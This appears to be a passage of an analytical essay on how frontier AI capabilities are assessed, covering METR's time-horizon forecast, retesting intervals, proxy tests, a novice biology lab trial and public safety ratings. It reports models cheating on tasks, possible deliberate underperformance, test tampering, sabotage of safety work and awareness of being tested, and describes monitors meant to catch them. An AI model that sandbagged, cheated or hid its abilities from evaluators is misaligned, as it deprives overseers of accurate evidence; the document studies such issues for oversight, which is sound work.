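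METR then considered whether a model with a 20-hour horizon could cause either danger. Such a model would still fail at least half the time on programming jobs that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Its horizon at 80 per cent success would be roughly a quarter as long. Agents had also done worse in messy real settings than on METR's tasks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A tenfold speed-up would need close to full automation, because people must read and correct what the AI writes. If that takes more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write the code themselves, the speed-up stays below tenfold even if the AI works instantly.

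The inference from task length in hours to harm is the least secure part of the argument. METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours. Two of the five examples it gave were entirely hypothetical, and it was still building versions of the other three. It tried two of those three on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier checkpoint, and all ten attempts failed. Those failures are good evidence about the model in November, but they don't establish how capable a model must be before it is dangerous.

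### What OpenAI vouched for

METR could not learn everything it needed from tests, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. It assumed the answers were true and did not verify them independently.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted | What METR could examine itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not teach the model to mislead evaluators | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no direct training pressure led the model to hide misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, which contained no sign of deliberate underperformance |
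| The model is not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The results fit the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute | The same transcripts, and experience with earlier models |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI knows | OpenAI knows of no directly contradictory evidence, and has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | Two other harnesses, and benchmark scores, some of which OpenAI supplied |
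| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and keeps some human oversight of security-critical functions | No check described |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | Confidential information | The information itself, which readers cannot see |

The assertion about techniques and tools matters a great deal because, if OpenAI had held back a method that doubled the model's horizon, the same projection for April would have been nearly 27 hours instead of 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR's limit of 20 hours would have been too low. A company can also give such an assurance honestly and be wrong, because "known" covers only what the people answering have found out. The bridge letters that service companies write between security audits have the same weakness. Financial auditors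 must also obtain written statements from a company's managers, but their standards do not accept those statements as sufficient evidence on their own.

METR had a weak way to test the assertion about hidden reasoning. In an earlier trial, its automated monitor had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples of deliberate underperformance. The monitor flagged seven of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and people who read them judged all seven to be false alarms. METR did not draw confident conclusions from such a small sample, and it thought the model could probably tell when METR was testing it.

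Developers' statements still have some value, because insiders know things that no outsider would discover in two weeks. On 12 November OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint METR was testing. METR collected its main results after that warning and shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November.

Assertions can also go out of date without any change to the model. For example, OpenAI could have started using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work in December, which would have made one of METR's assumptions false even though the weights were the same. An assessment that states how long it holds should therefore require the developer to report when an assertion stops being true. METR described no such arrangement, but wrote that it hoped to work with developers on ways to catch breaks in the trend early.

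### How the forecast turned out

METR added three more OpenAI models to its public tracker before the end of April 2026, according to its list of updates. All three were below the projection.

| OpenAI model | Date added | Estimated horizon | Share of 13 h 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February | 6 h 34 min | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February | 6 h 30 min | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, cheating counted as failure | 10 April | About 6 h | 45% |
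| GPT-5.4, cheating counted as success | 10 April | About 13 h | 97% |

The comparison mixes two sets of tasks, because METR made the forecast with its old suite and measured the later models with the enlarged one it introduced in January. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes, 46 per cent more than in the November report. Raising the projection by the same proportion gives about 19 hours 40 minutes, and the best of the three later models reached only a third of that. But no single conversion factor is right, because METR reported that the change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent. METR also added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex before its March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to a fifth. Both adjustments make the forecast look safer than it does in the table.

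On the enlarged suite, a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes in November that doubled every seven months would have reached about 6 hours 30 minutes by April. So the OpenAI models that METR measured improved at about the slower of the two rates in its original paper, and much more slowly than the rate on which the limit is based. The measurements are too noisy to support much more than that. METR says the uncertainty for a single model is often a factor of two in each direction, and twice GPT-5.2's estimate is just over 13 hours.

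METR's tracker also lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it has no published horizon, so the comparison may leave out OpenAI's best model of the period. It certainly leaves out OpenAI's unreleased models, which the forecast was meant to cover. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best internal models across the industry reach a little under two hours at 80 per cent success, compared with a bit over one hour for public models. If OpenAI's unreleased models were ahead by that much, they would probably still have been within the projection.

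A single success is weak support for the method. A limit with a 30 per cent chance of failing would still hold seven times in ten, and three related models from one company do not count as independent trials. METR would need to publish many such limits, for several developers, before anyone could tell whether they fail as rarely as intended.

METR might also have had trouble detecting a model that exceeded the 20-hour limit. To estimate how long a horizon the old suite could measure, it calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR treats this as a lower bound on what the suite could measure, but one with a strong upward bias. METR considers measurements from the enlarged suite unreliable above 16 hours, which includes any score over the 20-hour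 limit. An auditor should set a limit where the available test can show that a model has crossed it.

The November report's forecast was about OpenAI, so other developers' models do not test it, but they show the risk of applying it to the whole industry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, almost twice the best OpenAI result that did not depend on cheating. Treating the forecast as an industry-wide limit was much harder to justify by May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, came after the forecast's six months had ended.

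### How long an assessor can wait

METR fixed the period at six months and asked what could happen in that time. An assessor can also start with the level of capability that would be dangerous and work out how long it is safe to wait before testing again. Suppose the dangerous level is b times the tested level, and capability again doubles every D months. It reaches the dangerous level when the growth factor, 2^(t/D), equals b, so the longest safe interval is:

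t = D × log₂(b)

If the dangerous level is four times the tested one, capability must double twice to reach it. That takes eight months when the doubling time, D, is four months, and about six months when D is 89 days.

| Doubling time | Dangerous level is 2 times the tested level | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 8.8 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
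| 196 days | 6.4 months | 12.9 months | 19.3 months |

Poleg's *Old/New* gives 188 days rather than 196 for METR's long-run trend, which would shorten the fourfold interval in the last row by about two weeks. Using the recent trend instead of the long-run one matters far more, since it more than halves every interval. A wider margin extends the interval less than one might expect, because doubling the distance to the dangerous level adds only one doubling time.

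With METR's own numbers, the formula gives about six and a half months, close to the six that METR chose. The limit of 20 hours is 7.4 times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would reach the limit in about 257 days. Subtracting the 60-day head start leaves 197 days. If the true horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval, the same calculation gives a little over three months.

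### What shortens the interval

The formula assumes that the assessor has measured the model exactly, that testing takes no time, and that the developer has nothing better in reserve. An assessor can allow for all three:

t = D × log₂(b/e) − s − r

Here e is the factor by which the test may have understated the model, s is how far the developer's internal models are ahead, and r is the time needed to run the next test and act on it. Suppose b is 4, e is 2, s is 60 days and r is two weeks, about the time METR says a time horizon evaluation takes. With a doubling time of four months, the interval falls from eight months to about seven weeks. With a doubling time of 89 days, it falls from six months to about two weeks, and the next test would have to start almost as soon as the last one ended.

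Allowing a factor of two for error may be too strict in some cases. Much of METR's uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the suite, which affects all models in a similar way. If an assessor defines the dangerous level by comparison with another model on the same tasks, part of the error should cancel. The full allowance is justified when the dangerous level comes from another source, such as an estimate of what it takes to run a criminal business.

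The 60-day allowance, on the other hand, may now be too small. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's later investigation of Anthropic found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. The oldest was at least three months old when METR published its findings on 5 November. This finding concerns Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace in September, which might have delayed releases. Still, an assessor who reused the 60-day figure from 2025 without asking whether it still applied would be relying on an old assessment of the developer.

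Capability also rises in jumps, while the formula assumes a smooth curve. Lee points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. A steady four-month doubling would have produced a gain of 41 per cent over those two months. If the dangerous level is four times the tested one, a single release with a gain that large accounts for one of the two doublings needed to reach it. Someone who tests every eight months could finish a test the day before such a release and not test again until two more models had followed it. Testing at fixed intervals therefore needs a second trigger, such as a developer finishing training of a substantially better model.

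The doubling time can also change. If growth in time horizons sped up as much as METR found it had for Anthropic's models, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about two, and an eight-month interval to about four. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times once the estimate included recent internal models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) Outsiders who see only released models may notice an acceleration late.

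METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. In its 2025 report on OpenAI, METR had given an algorithmic breakthrough and a large increase in computing power as examples of what could break the trend. An auditor who watched only for those two events could have missed a change like the one at Anthropic. It is safer to make the conclusion depend on the measured pace of improvement, whatever the cause.

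The hardest quantity to supply is b, because nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level lies. For b, METR's 2025 report used a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers compared with researchers who have no AI. A year later, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The first figure is above the tenfold level and the second is far below it. The lower figure deserves more weight, because the self-reports came from informal polls and interviews, and an earlier METR study had found that experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI. But an assessor still cannot calculate an interval without deciding in advance which measurement to use.

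### The developers' own rules

Frontier developers wrote such intervals into their first safety policies. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains from better algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company planned to leave a margin, like b, between its warning levels and the dangerous levels above them, so that a model would trigger a warning before it could become dangerous between two tests.

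Both companies later loosened these rules. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six, and it applied this version to Claude Opus 4.1. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with an intention to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. There is a reasonable case for longer intervals, because good elicitation takes time and a team that must test every three months may repeat a mediocre test instead of building a better one.

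The faster models improve, the more they can change between tests on a fixed schedule. If horizons double every 89 days, a six-month rule written with METR's long-run trend in mind allows more than twice as much growth between tests as it would under that trend. A trigger based on effective compute adjusts better because it should fire sooner when algorithms improve faster. A trigger based on raw computing power would have missed much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

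In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models together. It committed to publishing them every three to six months. These reports can cover internal models that a test before a public release would miss, but the interval is still long compared with the pace of training. The three unreleased models that METR described finished training within about four months, so all three could finish between two reports published six months apart.

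Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who judged from her colleagues' report and the text of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that "in the coming weeks" the company would give its own analysis of where it stood. If Cotra is right, b is already below 1 and the formula gives a negative interval. More frequent testing would then come too late to give a warning, and it would be more useful to check whether the protections that the policy requires above the threshold are in place.

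## Indirect evidence in place of a direct test

The level at which a capability becomes dangerous is hard to find, partly because testers cannot let people attempt the harm to see whether a model helps them. Asking volunteers to build a biological weapon or attack a working power grid would be illegal and could cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, legal and safety problems often stop assessors from testing the full extent of a risk, so even realistic simulations tend to use stand-ins. Other tests are legal but so slow that developers can release new models before the tests end. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during one eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Developers therefore support many of their most serious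 safety claims with proxy assessments.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

The usual framework for such claims is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simple version for AI, the inability argument, which is that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This argument does not rely on safeguards, so a jailbreak or a looser filter would not invalidate it.

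*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. It begins with a harm scenario that specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, a technical non-expert uses a model to find and then exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers choose a set of exercises for each of these two steps. The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a practice system. A computer can grade them instantly.

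To set the pass mark, testers measure how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do on the exercises without the model, then put the mark where an apprentice would score. They then test the model, either working with a person or running mostly on its own. If the score stays below the mark, the developer concludes that the model cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level, and therefore that this scenario is of no concern.

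That conclusion replaces a claim about attacks with a claim about exercises. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution, and it is valid only if the exercises and test conditions represent the real task. They also divide the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into many narrower ones, which works only if the list is complete. They assume some of the completeness claims without evidence, such as the claim that poor testing and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons a test might understate its abilities.

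The template includes "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. A company in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios may omit them. A hostile state may also have a private collection of software flaws that would train the model better than anything the testers have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough that some unmeasured improvement would not matter.

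No proxy can cover a wholly new kind of attack, because nobody can list its steps in advance. For these attacks, the template requires the developer to watch for new threats, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and be able to take the model offline quickly. Developers cannot take an open-weight model offline once people have downloaded the weights.

Parts of the template are also dated. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models could underperform on purpose. A year later, METR searched transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for signs that the model had done so.

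### A current inability argument

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes a more recent argument of this kind. The two models share weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a conclusion it held "with some uncertainty".

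Anthropic can therefore no longer argue that its models are unable to help with known weapons, and has to rely on safeguards and restricted access instead. It already had difficulty making this argument for Claude Opus 4. That model's *System card* (2025) reports results from proxies that included virology questions, expert red-teaming and tests of evading DNA-order screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model could help enough to require its stricter ASL-3 protections, so it applied them.

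For CB-2, Anthropic used both human-run and automated tests. The automated ones involve modelling and designing RNA sequences, and predicting how well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, package their contents. A model could do well at both without being able to design a weapon. The inability argument relies on the assumption that any model able to replace a rare weapons expert would also do well on these tests. That is plausible for a model with broad scientific ability, but less certain for one whose strengths are in other areas of biology.

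Anthropic has also cleared models by comparing them with a more capable one, Mythos 5. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Such comparisons take little time, and they are convincing when the new model is clearly weaker and the reference model is clearly safe. But Anthropic had called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models, so the same doubt applies to Opus 5. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that benchmark comparisons become less reliable as models approach a threshold, because a small rise in score may then reflect a meaningful increase in risk.

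In a test of political and social manipulation, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. It is reasonable not to infer danger from success on an easy proxy. But if a low score would have cleared the model, then after an inconclusive high score the developer needs other evidence before it can claim the model is safe.

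### What benchmarks claim to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a model's capability is a "construct", a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. Researchers can still look for two signs that a set of tests is measuring it. Different tests of the same ability should broadly agree (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a hacking test ranks models in the same way as a general knowledge quiz, it may be measuring general ability and could miss a model that is unusually good at hacking.

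Many benchmarks offer little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of terms such as "harmlessness" often are.

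Choosing questions for convenience can subtly distort a benchmark's results. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The benchmark may still fairly measure performance on the exam, but citing it as a measure of mathematical reasoning makes a broader claim.

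The figure of 53.4 per cent may make the field look better than it is, because the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design better reflected what users want. However, the review covered conference papers up to 2024 and left out many tests that AI companies build for themselves, including some for dangerous capabilities. Reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately well. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members rely on benchmarks, also concedes that people often fail to check the validity of benchmarks properly.

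### Novices in a laboratory

The best check on a proxy is to compare it with a trial of something closer to the real task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

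The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The researchers tested whether that ability would help novices do laboratory work. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing AAV was a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

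| Completing the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people completed the sequence with model help and five without it. The forecasters overestimated how much the models would help novices succeed, and so would anyone who had inferred a large effect from the benchmarks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot such errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

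The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the later tasks, a larger share of the model group reached the step. An analysis designed after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that model help increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

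Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if model help doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36 per cent of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit that would still matter if the task were making a weapon.

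The trial also showed that a developer can choose the wrong proxy. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and practised observation, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at it, while DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than expected. A developer who had assumed cell culture was the main obstacle would have tested the wrong step. The Frontier Model Forum lists misidentifying the obstacle as one weakness of this kind of test.

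Even this trial was a proxy. The researchers made the work easier than a real project by supplying the equipment and materials and dividing it into distinct tasks, but harder by forbidding homework and outside help and allowing only eight weeks. The participants were mostly undergraduates rather than determined criminals. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about skilled attackers, who can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. A model might help experts before it helps novices, which weakens the template's suggestion that a model that cannot enable the simplest attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere.

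The Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's two named funders and had a seat on its advisory board, so the industry had some stake in the outcome. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, assessed samples without knowing which group they came from, and published the evidence of partial benefits alongside the main result.

The trial included Claude Opus 4, so its result can be compared with Anthropic's own judgement of May 2025. Anthropic's proxies could not rule out dangerous help from Opus 4, and the trial found no significant increase in completed work. These findings are compatible because failing to rule out dangerous help does not show that the model can provide it. If Anthropic was wrong, it erred on the side of caution. The trial is dated for later models, so it cannot refute Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1, released a year after the trial ended,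 can meaningfully help a person with basic training.

### Programmers with and without AI

Indirect evidence had also suggested that AI would make programmers faster. Models did well on coding benchmarks, and earlier studies, often with artificial tasks, had generally found that AI raised productivity. METR tested this on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The benchmarks had therefore overstated how useful the tools were to these developers on their own projects.

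METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results that were in the opposite direction from the first trial's.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
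| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later result excludes zero, but METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had trouble recording the hours of developers who ran several AI agents at once, and said its central estimate was probably a "bad proxy" for the real effect.

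A direct trial can become a proxy over time, because the developers still willing to work without AI no longer represent the rest. Repeating the same design would not solve this, so METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and records of how developers actually work.

The direction of an error matters more than its size when someone relies on a result. In early 2025 the benchmarks exaggerated the benefit of AI tools, which would have misled a company deciding whether to buy them but made a safety assessor more careful. An assessor who in late 2026 cited the 19 per cent slowdown as evidence that AI cannot speed up AI research would err by understating the risk. The original result may have been right for its time and participants, but METR itself believes the tools have probably helped developers more since then.

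### How much a cleared test is worth

Goemans and colleagues point out that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. An invented example illustrates what this would involve. Suppose that, before any testing, a new model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. A proxy test clears 10 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of safe ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is:

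P = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.0065

Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would clear 5 of the dangerous ones and 760 of the safe ones, so about 0.65 per cent of the cleared models would be dangerous. However, the test would also hold up the other 190 safe models.

Now suppose that attackers develop better ways of prompting models, while the testers keep using the old ones. The test would then clear half of the dangerous models, 25 in all, because their abilities appear only with the newer methods. It would still clear the same 760 safe models, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would rise to 3.2 per cent. This is nearly five times as high as before, and not much lower than the 5 per cent that the assessor started with. Someone who read only "cleared" in a report could not tell which of the two situations applied.

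The starting probability matters as well, and it may rise as developers build more capable models.

| Chance of danger before the test | After clearing a fresh test | After clearing the ageing test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 21% |

A test that was adequate for one generation of models may therefore be inadequate for the next, even if it is just as accurate. Running it again may not help. Two independent tests with the original accuracy would reduce the 5 per cent risk to about 0.08 per cent, but a dangerous model that passes one test will probably pass another that uses the same outdated prompts.

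Nobody knows the true rates for any test of catastrophic capabilities, because there is no set of models known to be dangerous to try it on. The example is useful mainly because it makes an assessor state how often a test would clear a dangerous model. An assessor who cannot estimate that rate even roughly has little basis for calling a cleared model safe.

### When a failed proxy supports "safe"

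Proxies are faster and less expensive than trials. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can complete a comparison based mostly on automated benchmarks within days, and a test of specific obstacles in a few days to a couple of weeks. They can also repeat automated tests on every version of a model. Trials with human participants are so expensive that the Forum doubts developers could run one for every model. Without proxies, a developer would have to release most models with no evidence about their most dangerous abilities, or wait months for a trial that might be too small to settle the question.

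A proxy can also give stronger evidence than its artificial setting suggests if it is easier than causing the harm. If every model that can help with a real attack can also solve a simple exercise, then a model that fails the exercise cannot help with the attack, even if the two tasks are not much alike. Solving the exercise does not show that a model is dangerous, so an easy proxy produces many false alarms, but it rarely makes a dangerous model look safe.

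The same reasoning fails if the exercise is harder than causing the harm, or requires different abilities. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it mishandles an unfamiliar tool, yet still give a human attacker the one piece of advice they lacked. It may also fail alone but succeed alongside another model with complementary strengths, a possibility the Forum says such tests typically miss. An assessor therefore has to establish that the exercise is easier than causing the harm for the kinds of attacker in the scenario, rather than assume this because the exercise looks simple.

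This order can also reverse after the test, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose an attack requires specialised code that only experts can write, and a model fails a simplified version of that coding task. If somebody later publishes a program that writes the code, the attacker no longer needs the model for that step, and the model might still supply everything else. The test result would still be accurate, but the task would no longer represent anything the attacker had to do.

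Easy proxies become less useful as models improve, because capable models pass them whether or not they are dangerous. Developers then need harder tests, which are closer in difficulty to the harm itself. Anthropic already has this problem with CB-2, where a convincing proxy would have to be easier than replacing a rare expert but too hard for a model that can already help with known weapons. The Forum suggests running realistic trials periodically to assess the general level of risk, then applying the findings to representative models. The same trials could help developers set pass marks for cheaper tests. Hong's trial could help set these marks for mid-2025 models, but a later model with higher scores would be outside the range anyone has checked.

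## Ratings compiled from public evidence

Several organisations grade AI companies mainly by comparing what the companies publish with a list of good practices, rather than by putting questions to a model as a benchmark does. These organisations have no right to enter a company's offices, examine its unreleased models or demand documents.

### Who grades what

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected system cards, research papers, press reports, and published benchmark scores, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains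 they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 (C+), and Mistral lowest, at 0.33 (F). Anthropic's average includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable future systems. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result.

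Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a B to a C, the domain average would fall by 0.2 and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.033, which is enough to account for OpenAI's lower grade. The institute also added two indicators, lost two reviewers and gained one between the two editions. Its chapter on results still gives OpenAI a C+.

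SaferAI, another non-profit, rates how companies say they will manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain its method. They scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each score is a percentage for one version of a framework, so it goes out of date when the company revises the document. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

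*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 developers' disclosure on 100 indicators, such as whether a company describes its training data. The average score was 40 (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

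MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades systems rather than companies. The first full version of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, sends a system about 12,000 unpublished prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. Other AI models judge whether each reply breaks the rules, and the system receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Most grades are relative to a reference built from small open-weight models. A system rated Good gives roughly as many bad replies as the reference, and one rated Very Good gives fewer than half as many. To be rated Excellent, a system must give bad replies to fewer than one prompt in a thousand. Each grade applies to a named version, so a reader can check whether that version is still on sale. The prompts are single questions, so a good grade is weak evidence about long conversations and no evidence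 about whether an agent can break into a network.

### When a company does not answer

Five of the nine companies returned the institute's survey in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Not responding can hurt a company's rating because the reviewers have less to read and because answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

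xAI had answered in late 2025, when it received a C for information sharing. It did not answer in 2026 and received a D. Meta did the reverse, and its grade rose from D- to D+. The survey cannot explain everything, because Z.ai answered both times and still fell from C- to D. But a reader who sees xAI's grade fall might suppose that its products had become more dangerous, when part of the fall may reflect an unreturned questionnaire.

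The institute does not always count missing information against a company. If a developer publishes nothing about whether outsiders can fine-tune its frontier models or download their weights, the institute assumes the safer case, that they cannot. On whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The institute accepts that the lack of reports does not demonstrate good governance.

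Gaps in benchmark results can even raise an average. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests, the sheet lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a score of 0.00 for social bias and an average of 0.87. The other four scores average 0.87, and including the zero would reduce the average to 0.70. Random guessing on the multiple-choice social bias test would score well above zero, so the zero probably reflects a technical failure, and leaving it out may be right. But xAI's Grok 4.3 also averages 0.87, including a mediocre 0.63 for social bias, so the two models look equal only because Gemini's result is missing.

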